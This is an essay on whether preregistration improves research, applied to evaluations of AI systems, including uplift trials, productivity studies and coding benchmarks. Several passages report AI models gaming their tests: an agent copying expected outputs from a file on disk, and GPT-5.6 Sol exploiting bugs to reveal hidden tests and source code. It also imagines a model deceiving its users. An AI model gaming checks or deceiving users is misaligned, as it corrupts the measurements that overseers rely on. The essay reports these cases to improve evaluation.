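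According to PLOS, Brodeur found no difference between preregistered and unregistered trials overall, but trials with full pre-analysis plans seemed to have less p-hacking. For example, if an economist registers a job-training trial with only "earnings" as its outcome, earnings could be weekly, monthly or annual, the economist could adjust for any of four sets of background characteristics, and people with no income could be included or excluded. All 24 possible analyses would be consistent with the registration, while a pre-analysis plan would specify which one to use.

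Economists who write detailed plans may be more careful in other ways, so the plans may not explain the difference. A search for p-values clustered around 0.05 also misses p-hacking that pushes results far past the threshold. But the finding helps explain why a brief registration might have mattered more in heart-disease trials. When the registered outcome is death within 30 days, researchers have little room to redefine it. An AI evaluation is usually more like the job-training trial, because naming a model and a benchmark leaves the prompt, the harness, the scoring and much else undecided.

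### The retraction of a paper on replicability

Researchers can also preregister parts of a project in detail but leave out the analysis behind its main claim. This happened in a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by John Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, the head of the Center for Open Science. Four laboratories discovered 16 new effects in social and behavioural science and then tried to replicate each one four times, using large samples, preregistration and open materials. Most of the replications succeeded, which the paper presented as evidence that such practices make high replicability achievable.

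Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected to how the paper calculated its replication rate. According to Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, earlier projects had divided the number of effects that replicated by the number tested, whereas Protzko and colleagues calculated the share of all individual replications that were significant. Suppose 12 of the 16 effects replicated in all four attempts and the other four replicated in two. The rate would be 56 out of 64, or 88%, by individual replications, but 12 out of 16, or 75%, if an effect had to replicate every time to count. Because all four laboratories used the recommended practices, the project also had no comparison group to show how the same effects would have performed without them.

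The more serious dispute was about preregistration. The researchers had preregistered the individual experiments, but not the combined analysis of replicability that supported the claim in the paper's title, although the paper said that they had. The project originally aimed to study why effects sometimes shrink when researchers repeat an experiment. In September 2024, the journal retracted the paper. Its editors concluded that the researchers had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, chosen some measures and analyses after seeing the data, and reported the data and analyses incompletely. The researchers all agreed to the retraction because of the false statement about preregistration, but they disputed the other criticisms.

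The retraction removes what had looked like strong evidence that the practices work, but it does not show that they fail or that the 16 effects are false. Critics found the problem by comparing the paper with the project's dated records, which the researchers had made available. People who checked other papers this way have often found undisclosed deviations.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a later and much larger study in *Nature*, researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. The replications produced a significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Half of the replications had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so small samples are unlikely to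 explain most of the failures, unless the true effects are much smaller than the originals suggested.

This baseline comes mostly from before preregistration became common, so it doesn't show how registered studies would have done. To find out, researchers would need to replicate a similar number of registered findings and compare the replication rates.

### What fewer positive results can mean

A fall in positive results could mean that registration reduces bias. It could also mean that researchers register riskier hypotheses, or that those who register were already less inclined to search for significance. These explanations lead to different predictions:

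| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Less bias | Registered tests of the same hypothesis show smaller effects, and their positive results replicate more often |
| Riskier hypotheses | Experts who see only the hypotheses, and not the results, rate the registered ones as less likely to be true |
| Different researchers | The same people's unregistered papers also contain unusually few positive results |

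More than one explanation could be right at once. A fair comparison should also use studies of similar power, since a low-powered study can miss a real effect even when researchers report it honestly. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) set out to build a database that pairs registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers, partly because there was little evidence on whether the format works. Closer matching can rule out differences in topic and journal, but not in researchers' reasons for choosing a format.

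Parapsychology provides an unusual comparison because most scientists believe that psychic abilities don't exist. If they are right, both registered and unregistered experiments test false hypotheses, and about 5% of tests should succeed by chance. Riskier hypotheses in the registered papers could not then explain a higher success rate in the unregistered ones. Wiseman and colleagues compared the two kinds of paper in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which pioneered registered reports, and found what they call circumstantial evidence that registration reduced questionable research practices. However, researchers chose whether to register, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so.

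Random assignment would deal with all of these differences at once. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, describes randomised trials of a related policy at several journals. Under this policy, editors commit to publishing a revised paper before they know the results of the extra work that reviewers requested. The journals follow a common protocol, which they can adapt to their own procedures. These trials should help to show how a promise of publication affects what researchers report. They will reveal less about the effects of planning a whole study in advance, because the policy applies only after researchers have completed and submitted a paper.

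The evidence on registered reports remains thin even in psychology, where researchers have studied them most. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, presented in June 2026 at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reports a search for studies of how the format spreads, how it works and what it achieves. It describes the evidence found as limited.

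### Does it matter when an analysis was chosen?

Some critics think these comparisons miss the point, because the date of a plan should not affect how convincing a result is. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a result is informative when a good theory connects the hypothesis to the test, and that a time stamp cannot supply that connection. For example, a theory that stress harms memory might not specify how much stress or what kind of memory. Researchers could register the prediction that students will remember fewer words during exam week. If the students remember just as many, the researchers can say that exams weren't stressful enough. If they remember fewer, lack of sleep might explain it equally well. The prediction was fixed in advance, but it did not follow from the theory. If the theory were precise, readers could work out whether the test followed from it, regardless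 of when the researchers thought of the test.

Devezer and colleagues made a statistical version of the argument in 2021. The validity of an inference depends on whether the calculation matches how the researchers obtained the result, not on when they chose it, so a registered analysis can still be badly wrong. Suppose researchers compare two groups of people, each of whom answers ten questions, and treat every answer as if it came from a different person. If the correlation between any two answers from the same person is 0.5, the true standard error is about 2.3 times the one they calculate. They will find a false positive about 40% of the time instead of 5%, even if they follow their plan exactly.

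An analysis that researchers chose after seeing the data can also be valid if the calculation accounts for the choice. For example, a stricter threshold that corrects for ten tests works with or without a registered plan, as long as there were only ten. The rule that the same data cannot both suggest and test a hypothesis therefore applies only to standard tests, which assume that nobody chose the hypothesis by looking at the data.

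Chris Donkin, one of Szollosi's co-authors, went further at the Royal Society workshop, arguing that choosing an analysis because it was announced beforehand is as arbitrary as choosing it for its p-value. Bastian replies in her report for PLOS that choosing by p-value is not arbitrary, because it consistently favours positive results and so distorts the whole literature. Registration need only reduce that distortion enough to be worth the effort.

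The psychologist Daniël Lakens, who co-wrote *An Excess of Positive Results*, argues that preregistration lets readers judge how severely researchers have tested a claim. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Two papers could report the same analysis of the same data, with p = 0.03, even though one team planned only that analysis and the other tried 20 and reported the best. If there is no real effect, the second procedure is far more likely to produce a false positive. The published papers could be identical, so readers need some other evidence of what the researchers did.

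Lakens's argument is a good answer to Devezer and colleagues. Researchers can correct for trying ten analyses, but without a plan or a complete record, readers have to take their word that there were ten. Registration gives readers information they need to judge whether a calculation is valid, though it does not make the calculation valid. The argument will appeal less to statisticians who hold that evidence depends only on the data observed, and not on what the researchers might have done with other data. But even they need to know about results that the researchers left out.

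Szollosi and colleagues' objection is harder to answer, because a severe test of a prediction provides little evidence about a theory that doesn't imply it. Stage 1 reviewers might notice the weak connection between theory and prediction, as they might notice the faulty standard error, but a time stamp alone will correct neither. Many evaluations of AI systems make a narrower claim that needs little theory, for example that one agent fixes more bugs than another on a defined set of tasks. The main doubt about such a claim is often how many versions of the comparison the researchers tried, and a registered plan can help to settle that.

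## Which claims about AI gain most from a registered plan

A detailed plan takes time to write, and few teams will want one for every comparison they run. A plan is most worthwhile when a wrong answer would do harm, when researchers could defend many ways of running the study, and when the study would be hard to repeat.

Registration mainly reduces false positives, which are findings of an effect, ability or tendency that isn't there. In a safety test, though, the worse mistake is often a false negative, such as missing a dangerous ability. A registered plan protects against that only if it also commits the testers to a large enough sample and a serious attempt to make the model succeed.

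### Effects on people: a trial in a biology laboratory

Studies of how AI affects people benefit most from a registered plan. Like medical trials, they are expensive and few teams will repeat them. By the time anyone does, the models will have changed. The results can also influence decisions about safety. If researchers overestimate how much a chatbot helps novices with dangerous biology, developers may block legitimate questions from students and scientists, and if they underestimate it, developers may release a model without the safeguards it needs.

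*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the researchers describe as the largest public one of its kind. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff gave no technical help, and the virus does not cause disease.

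The researchers filed a plan on AsPredicted before the participants started. Their primary outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. They registered a fuller statistical plan after the trial had begun, but before the analysts knew who was in which group. One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, so without a registered outcome a sceptic might suspect that the researchers had picked one that showed no benefit.

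Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models greatly lowering or greatly raising the completion rate.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and chose a sample with a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

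Because of these low numbers, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

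The two results don't conflict, because one is for finishing three hard tasks and the other is for an average task, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. The registered result is that the trial did not detect a benefit, which is much weaker than showing that there was none. According to the paper's abstract, the models "did not substantially increase" completion, but an interval that reaches 2.62 cannot rule out a substantial increase.

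The later estimate is best read as a hypothesis that language models may help novices modestly. The figure of 85.5% doesn't account for the researchers' decision to pool the tasks after seeing the data. They compared four versions of the analysis and got similar pooled estimates from all of them, so the result doesn't depend on which of the four they chose. Another team could now register the pooled analysis as its main test. Neither result should be applied to current models, because the trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

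In the cell-growing task, the registered plan prevented the team from choosing its sample after seeing the results. In the full sample, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). A team without a plan could have excluded everyone who attended fewer sessions, which would have seemed reasonable, and announced that AI helps novices grow human cells. The registered analysis included everyone and treated this task as one of four secondary tests. A strict correction for four tests would require p below 0.0125, which neither result meets.

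The researchers made two changes to their original plan, and the paper discloses both. They replaced the registered statistical test because it relies on an approximation that fails when successes are rare. After the trial had ended, they also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original target, because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach it. Changing a target so late would normally be alarming, but the assessors and analysts were blinded, meaning they didn't know who had used AI. The staff who assessed the samples saw only coded labels, with both groups mixed together, so they could not know which group an easier target would favour. A time stamp on the plan would not have given this protection by itself.

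### Programmers and persuasion

A trial's design can also limit some choices. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools speed up skilled programmers. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which each programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed that it had reduced it by 20%.

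The paper's methods section does not mention a registered plan. But the programmers had to describe each task, and predict how long it would take, before they learned whether they could use AI for it. They therefore couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a task into several smaller ones. The predictions also let the researchers adjust for difficulty using information that AI could not have affected.

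The study's design allowed several analyses. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, while the main analysis, which adjusts for predicted difficulty, gives 19%. Extreme assumptions about missing data change the 19% to 14% or 23%. All the alternatives that Becker and colleagues report point to a slowdown, so they did not get that finding by choosing a convenient method. Its statistical significance is less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and a method that allows for chance in the selection of programmers gives a somewhat wider one. A registered plan would have specified which interval to treat as the main one.

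One of the paper's exploratory findings was more fragile. The only programmer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, the AI code editor that most participants used, worked faster with AI, which suggested that practice might remove the slowdown. After publication, a second programmer told the researchers about having used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Adding their tasks changed the estimate for experienced users from about 25% faster to roughly no difference. The researchers had already warned that they had too little data for firm conclusions about such subgroups.

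In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new participants, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More programmers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

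Registration could have set out how to treat unfinished tasks, and how many refusals or withheld tasks would make the comparison uninformative, though it cannot make people take part in a study. METR's update mentions no such rule. METR had good evidence for its doubts and published the weak result anyway, but a less scrupulous team could blame selective participation only when it disliked the answer. An exaggerated speed-up could lead firms to hire too few programmers, while a missed one could lead forecasters to underestimate how quickly AI is accelerating AI research.

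Such trials can also study political persuasion, where the outcome needs especially careful definition. Suppose a team tests whether a chatbot persuades voters better than human campaigners do. It could measure opinions immediately, measure them a month later, or count donations, and it could compare the chatbot with volunteers or professionals, which makes six possible comparisons. If the chatbot had no advantage, the chance of at least one false positive could reach 26%. A false positive might lead governments to restrict a harmless use of AI, while a false negative could leave an election exposed to manipulation. A plan that names one comparison as the main test costs little compared with recruiting thousands of voters.

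### One system against another

Claims that one system beats another are far more common, and errors in them usually do less harm. A false positive leads customers to buy the wrong product or researchers to build on a method that doesn't work, while a false negative leaves a real improvement unused.

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for planning and registering evaluations, partly because developers have an incentive to make their own systems look good. They compare this with drug companies' incentive to show that their drugs work. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, or compare it with a rival only where the comparison is favourable. Recent system cards (documents describing a new model and its test results) from some of the largest developers contain very little about why the developers chose those benchmarks or whether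 they ran others.

Whether a comparison between two methods is worth registering can depend on what the methods will be used for. Søgaard and colleagues imagine two researchers at a social media company, each choosing between two methods of classifying posts. One method sometimes performs better, but its performance varies more with its settings. The researcher who needs to detect hate speech should probably choose the steadier method, while the one sorting posts by topic can risk using the more variable one. By the same reasoning, a claim that a new method detects hate speech better is worth registering, but a similar claim about sorting posts by topic may not be.

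Open tasks and code further reduce the need for registration, because a rival can rerun the comparison and publish a correction, though this helps only if someone does it. Registration is more valuable when the system's seller runs the test, when the tasks are private, or when each run is too expensive for outsiders to repeat.

### What a model can do and what it cannot

Safety tests often measure whether a model has reached a threshold, such as being able to break into a protected computer network unaided. A wrong result may delay or needlessly restrict a useful model (a false positive) or lead to the public release of a dangerous one (a false negative).

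Testers need only one success to show that a model can break into a network, but to show that it cannot, they would have to rule out success with every prompt, tool, harness and computing budget that someone might try. Søgaard and colleagues describe this as the difference between "some" and "all". They argue that negative results are rare in language research because showing that a technique helps takes one good implementation, whereas showing that it never helps means testing all of them.

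Registered plans matter more for claims of average improvement than for claims that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a network, the testers can be sure it succeeded by inspecting what it did and checking that nobody had leaked the password. They can't be as sure that a significant difference between two average scores is real. If they test 20 versions of a useless technique, one or more will probably appear to help by chance. This makes it easy to p-hack the claim that a technique works in at least one version, and readers may take that claim to mean that the technique works in general.

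For a negative result, testers can at least calculate how often the model might succeed. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 failures in 60 attempts, the bound is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts, which gives 5%.

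| Independent attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 4.9% may still be dangerous. Someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound is reassuring only if each attempt takes substantial resources or if a failed attempt would alert the defenders.

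The attempts must also be independent. If testers run ten tasks six times each, and the model always fails a given task for the same reason, they learn little more than they would from ten attempts. The bound could then be closer to 26% than 5%.

Most importantly, the calculation covers only the elicitation that the testers used. Sixty failures with one harness don't rule out a far higher success rate with another, as happened for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The testers could justifiably conclude that the model's success rate on these tasks is probably below 5% with the registered tools, prompts and budget. To claim that the model cannot do the tasks, they would also need to argue that no realistic user would get much better results from it.

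A registered plan adds most when testers expect to declare a model safe. A company that wants to release the model benefits from a weak test, so it has an incentive to stop trying too soon. The plan should set a minimum amount of elicitation, but testers who later find a better method should use it and report both results. Carro and colleagues describe many safety evaluations as a search for the worst case, and a plan that prohibited stronger attempts would defeat that purpose.

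Testers don't need a registered plan to report a verified success, and they shouldn't delay a warning to write one. They may need a plan if the threshold is a rate or an effect on people. A claim that a system "solves half of these tasks" depends on how the tasks were chosen and scored, and a claim that it "doubles a novice's chance of success" requires a trial like the one in the biology laboratory.

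### Tendencies and first observations

A claim that a model tends to lie is about how often it lies across a range of situations, and a transcript in which it lies to its user shows only that it can. If researchers wrongly report such a tendency, developers may retrain the model to remove a fault it doesn't have, perhaps making it worse at other things. If they miss a real one, a company may give a deceptive agent access to its accounts.

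The choice of situations largely determines the answer, as Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring in language models showed. Suppose a team writes 40 scenarios and runs each one 50 times. The model deceives its user in 90% of runs in two scenarios and never in the other 38. Its average deception rate is 4.5%, but its highest rate in any scenario is 90%. The average is more relevant to ordinary use, if the scenarios resemble it. The highest rate matters more if an attacker could create those conditions, or if a single deception could be disastrous.

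A team that decides which variations to count, and how to combine them, after seeing the results can make the same model look safe or alarming. To avoid this, Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of variations and a rule for combining them, such as taking the average or the worst case. Claims about a model's tendencies are good candidates for registration because there are so many choices to make and each experiment costs so little.

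Researchers cannot register a finding they do not expect. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a 2019 study of a model trained on text in many languages. Its researchers found that what the model learned in one language carried over to others, even those with different scripts, and that this transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. They could hardly have listed these patterns before they explored the model.

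Requiring a registered plan at the outset would discourage the discovery of new behaviours. A false report of a new behaviour mostly wastes the time of those who try to reproduce it. Overlooking or suppressing a real one could be much worse, because the next person to notice it may be a customer or a criminal. Researchers should publish first observations quickly, label them as exploratory and report how much they tried before finding them. If the behaviour matters, a registered follow-up can then test how common it is.

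### Who should have to register

Søgaard and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper for being unregistered only if it tests a stated claim and concerns an application where society has a low tolerance for error, such as legal or medical decision support. Other researchers could still register voluntarily. Søgaard and colleagues argue that attempts to reduce false positives also tend to reduce true discoveries. They add that mistakes in language research mostly waste computing power and working time, and that others can correct them quickly using open data and code.

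The argument that registration leads to lost discoveries is only partly right, because a registered team can still explore its data and label what it finds as exploratory. The argument that mistakes matter little has also weakened since 2023. Carro and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice now rely on evaluations, so more studies could do harm if they are wrong. Søgaard and colleagues already accepted in 2023 that training very large models might be an exception, because few people can afford to repeat it.

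Under their proposal, someone must also decide which studies are risky. They suggest the ethics reviewers who already examine some conference papers, but admit that the judgement can be hard. The reviewers would have to make it before the experiment, whereas they usually see a paper only once the work is finished.

Vaccaro wants registration to become standard for experiments on AI agents, whatever the application. At a minimum, journals and conferences should ask authors whether they registered and, if not, why. Reviewers should expect unregistered papers to include thorough robustness checks and a full account of what the researchers tried. Funders should consider requiring registration, as they already do for clinical trials.

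The economist John Horton and his colleagues argued in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro sees the low cost as a reason to preregister, and points out that registration has become widely accepted among researchers who combine the results of published studies, even though they can also reanalyse their data at almost no cost.

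Horton's point is partly right, because a sceptical reader can rerun a cheap experiment with different prompts. But readers seldom do, and they can't once a company has withdrawn the model. Cheap experiments are also easier to register, because a team that has finished exploring can write down its best hypothesis, file it, and collect fresh data the same afternoon.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call a registration mandate "a viable avenue" for improving AI research, though publishers and reviewers would have to agree to it. They worry that policymakers cannot tell reliable findings from unreliable ones, which gives companies more room to influence regulation in their favour. They also suggest that reproducibility standards could be compulsory for all AI research, or at least for research that governments use to make policy.

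One of their main examples is a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Governments cited it in support of spending cuts, but other economists later found missing data and errors in its calculations. The case shows that a faulty study can do great harm through policy, but it is a better argument for sharing data than for registration, because a registered plan would not have corrected the arithmetic.

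Unlike voluntary registration, a mandate would let outsiders count unpublished studies, as they can in medicine. But researchers who register only because they must may write plans too vague to constrain them, like the brief registrations in economics. A rule for journals and conferences would also not cover the system cards that developers publish themselves, which contain many of the results that matter most for safety. Regulators or customers who commission evaluations would have to require registration for those.

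Whether Vaccaro or Søgaard and colleagues are right depends largely on how often false results in cheap AI experiments go uncorrected. Registering everything wastes effort if other researchers catch most false results within months, but Vaccaro's default is better if most go uncorrected. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite signs that many findings in computing are hard to reproduce, but this doesn't show how many of the failures registration would have prevented.

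Until someone measures this, requiring a registered plan for every study is hard to justify. The case is much stronger for trials with people, claims that a model is safe, and studies that will inform decisions to release or restrict a system. For other studies, whether to require a plan depends on the claim and on who could check it.

| Claim | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Whether to register |
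|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes what people can do or believe | Needless restrictions, or money spent on tools that don't help | Missing safeguards, or an unnoticed effect on work or politics | Yes, before recruiting anyone; consider a registered report |
| One system is better than another | The wrong purchase, or research built on a poor method | A real improvement goes unused | Yes if the seller runs the test, errors could hurt people or repeats are expensive; otherwise optional |
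| A model has a dangerous ability | A delayed or over-restricted model | Release of a dangerous model | Report a verified success at once; register if the threshold is a rate or an effect on people |
| A model is below a safety threshold | The same, if testers wrongly find the ability | The same, if testers fail to find it | Yes, with a minimum amount of elicitation and freedom to try harder |
| A model tends to behave in a certain way | Retraining to remove a fault that isn't there | An unreliable agent in a position of trust | Yes, with the full set of situations and a rule for combining them |
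| Someone has seen a new behaviour for the first time | Time wasted on attempts to reproduce it | A risk that nobody investigates | No; publish it as exploratory, then register a follow-up if it matters |

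## Why exploratory evaluation fits a fixed plan poorly

Evaluators who get early access to a new model usually have little time and no firm hypothesis. They try something, read what the model did, and decide what to try next. A plan that fixed every step in advance would obstruct this work, which produces many of the hypotheses that researchers later register.

### The first days with a new model

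Suppose a team has one week to examine an unreleased coding agent. On Monday the team runs 50 varied tasks with its usual harness, and the agent solves 10. The transcripts show that the harness cut off 15 runs because a single command took longer than two minutes. When the team raises the limit and repeats all 50 tasks, the agent solves 20. Then someone notices that in three of the 20 successful runs, the agent searched the disk, found a file containing the expected output and copied it. By Wednesday the team is writing new tasks to learn when the agent looks for answer files and whether telling it not to prevents this.

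| What the evaluators do | Effect of a plan that fixes every step |
|---|---|
| Probe many kinds of task for failures | Makes the plan meaningless, because the team has no prediction to test |
| Improve the elicitation | Blocks it; the team would have to report 10 of 50, which reflects the time limit more than the agent |
| Read transcripts | Does little harm; the plan can say who reads how many, but not what they will find |
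| Follow a surprise | Delays it, because each follow-up needs a new plan and the team has only a week |

Registered plans allow deviations, so the team could keep changing its plan and disclosing each change. But Søgaard and colleagues point out that registration loses its benefit if researchers update their plans too often or register too many hypotheses. By Wednesday this team's plan would be mostly amendments, and readers would learn no more from it than from a dated log.

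### Discovery, prestige and speed

Søgaard and colleagues present the debate as a dialogue between a sceptic and a defender of registration. The sceptic argues that many language researchers start out simply wanting to understand a model, or suspecting that several factors interact in an interesting way. The sceptic's example is the 2019 study of multilingual BERT, a model whose knowledge was found to carry over between languages. The defender replies that the researchers could have listed in advance what they meant to explore, such as differences in script and grammar. The sceptic answers that the languages' ancestry might have proved more interesting than their grammar, and that researchers who kept to their list would then have missed it.

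The defender's better reply is that such work is exploratory and need not be registered. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for registered reports in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, agrees. He considers the format suitable only for experiments that test a hypothesis, and thinks exploratory research is necessary for developing hypotheses. Both sides therefore accept that exploration can continue if researchers label it, but they disagree about the drawbacks of the label.

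The sceptic says that supervisors would steer their students towards confirmatory work if registration became a "badge of honor". Epidemiologists had the same worry when their field debated registration, and two of them complained in 2012 that hypotheses specified in advance "often take little risk". Researchers who have publicly predicted a result may also defend it more stubbornly. The defender, however, would welcome a bias towards confirmatory research.

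Labelling work as exploratory is not enough if journals and conferences reward confirmed claims. Suppose a conference accepted 30% of papers with a registered test and 15% of papers marked as exploratory. Honestly labelling a paper as exploratory would halve its chance of acceptance. Some researchers would explore less, and others would explore in private and register only the idea that had already worked. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates doing this with ten wounded soldiers. He suspects that the heart is the seat of compassion and the brain the seat of reason, looks at the soldiers, and registers only the hypothesis about the brain.

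To prevent this, conferences would have to judge exploratory papers by separate standards, such as how fully they describe the search and whether they propose a clear test. Søgaard and colleagues want researchers to be able to reclassify a study as exploratory without affecting its acceptance. One of their reviewers suggested that researchers publish an interim report on the registered result before they register another hypothesis. Both ideas depend on reviewers following the rules, and the sceptic observes that reviewers already seem to consider competing work from the previous three months despite being told to disregard it.

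Incentives in AI research currently mostly favor new ideas over registered tests. Few researchers register anything, and Gundersen accepts that for a novel idea, quick publication matters more than rigorous evaluation. A little prestige for registered tests would probably correct this imbalance. Evidence from psychology is also mildly reassuring, because reviewers rated registered reports about as novel as ordinary papers. But that comparison covered only published papers, so it cannot show which risky ideas researchers never pursued.

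One objection is that AI changes so quickly that a result may be obsolete before it appears. On one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. Gundersen thinks registered reports are unsuitable when time is short, because researchers must wait for the reviews before starting. The sceptic in the dialogue adds that fast work allows rapid replication, and that slow projects can become "too big to fail", which tempts researchers to see what they hoped to see.

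This objection is strong against peer-reviewed plans for studies of a single model version, but much weaker against unreviewed plans, because the team doesn't have to wait for reviewers. The defender also has a point that experiments on large models are becoming expensive, so researchers lose more when a badly designed one fails.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can set a rule in advance and still be unable to answer their main question. This happened to METR (2026) in June, when it set out to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test contained over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

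METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and the estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

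| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer, the lowest figure would place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

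METR already had its rule, for good reason. By June 2025, it was reporting that recent models cheated on its tasks. The rule settled which figure was comparable with earlier models' scores. It also gave readers less reason to suspect favouritism, a concern because OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was for confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information.

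The rule could not determine how capable the model was. Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard those attempts. If the model had been unable to cheat, its rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%. Evaluators who discard the cheating attempts assume that, without cheating, the model would have done as well in them as in the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If it cheats in all ten attempts, discarding them leaves no data. METR faced this problem on several of its longest and most informative tasks.

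Any rule for handling cheating also relies on someone recognising it. A plan could require two people to read each suspicious transcript without knowing how their verdict would affect the estimate. It could also rule out reporting a single figure if, for example, changing the treatment of cheating more than doubled the result. METR had no such condition, but still said that none of its three figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

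A condition set in advance would have shown that METR wasn't dismissing a number because it was inconvenient, but it would not have made the number better. A better number would require tasks that are harder to exploit, and the transcripts of this evaluation are the best guide to writing them.

### Defective tasks in two coding benchmarks

Automatic scoring avoids some of these judgements but can hide faults for longer. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real bug and accepts its fix only if the corrected software passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers examine each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported many faults that the engineers had missed.

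At least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. Other tests checked for extra features. In one case, the tests covered three bugs when the problem description included only one.

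A team that had registered a clear plan to run all 500 tasks and count a fix only if it passed every test would have had to keep all 82 defective problems. Its conclusions about what the model cannot do would be badly wrong. A comparison of two prompts would suffer less, because tasks that are impossible with either prompt only shrink the measured difference between them. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a 10-point gain on the sound ones appears as a 7-point gain overall.

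Removing defective tasks after seeing the scores can also bias the results. OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had struggled with, so it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions but not tests that accept bad ones. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, and all 82 defective ones are among its failures. Deleting those 82 raises its score from 80% to 96%, even if some of the 400 passes were undeserved. OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had also found that every model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from its training data.

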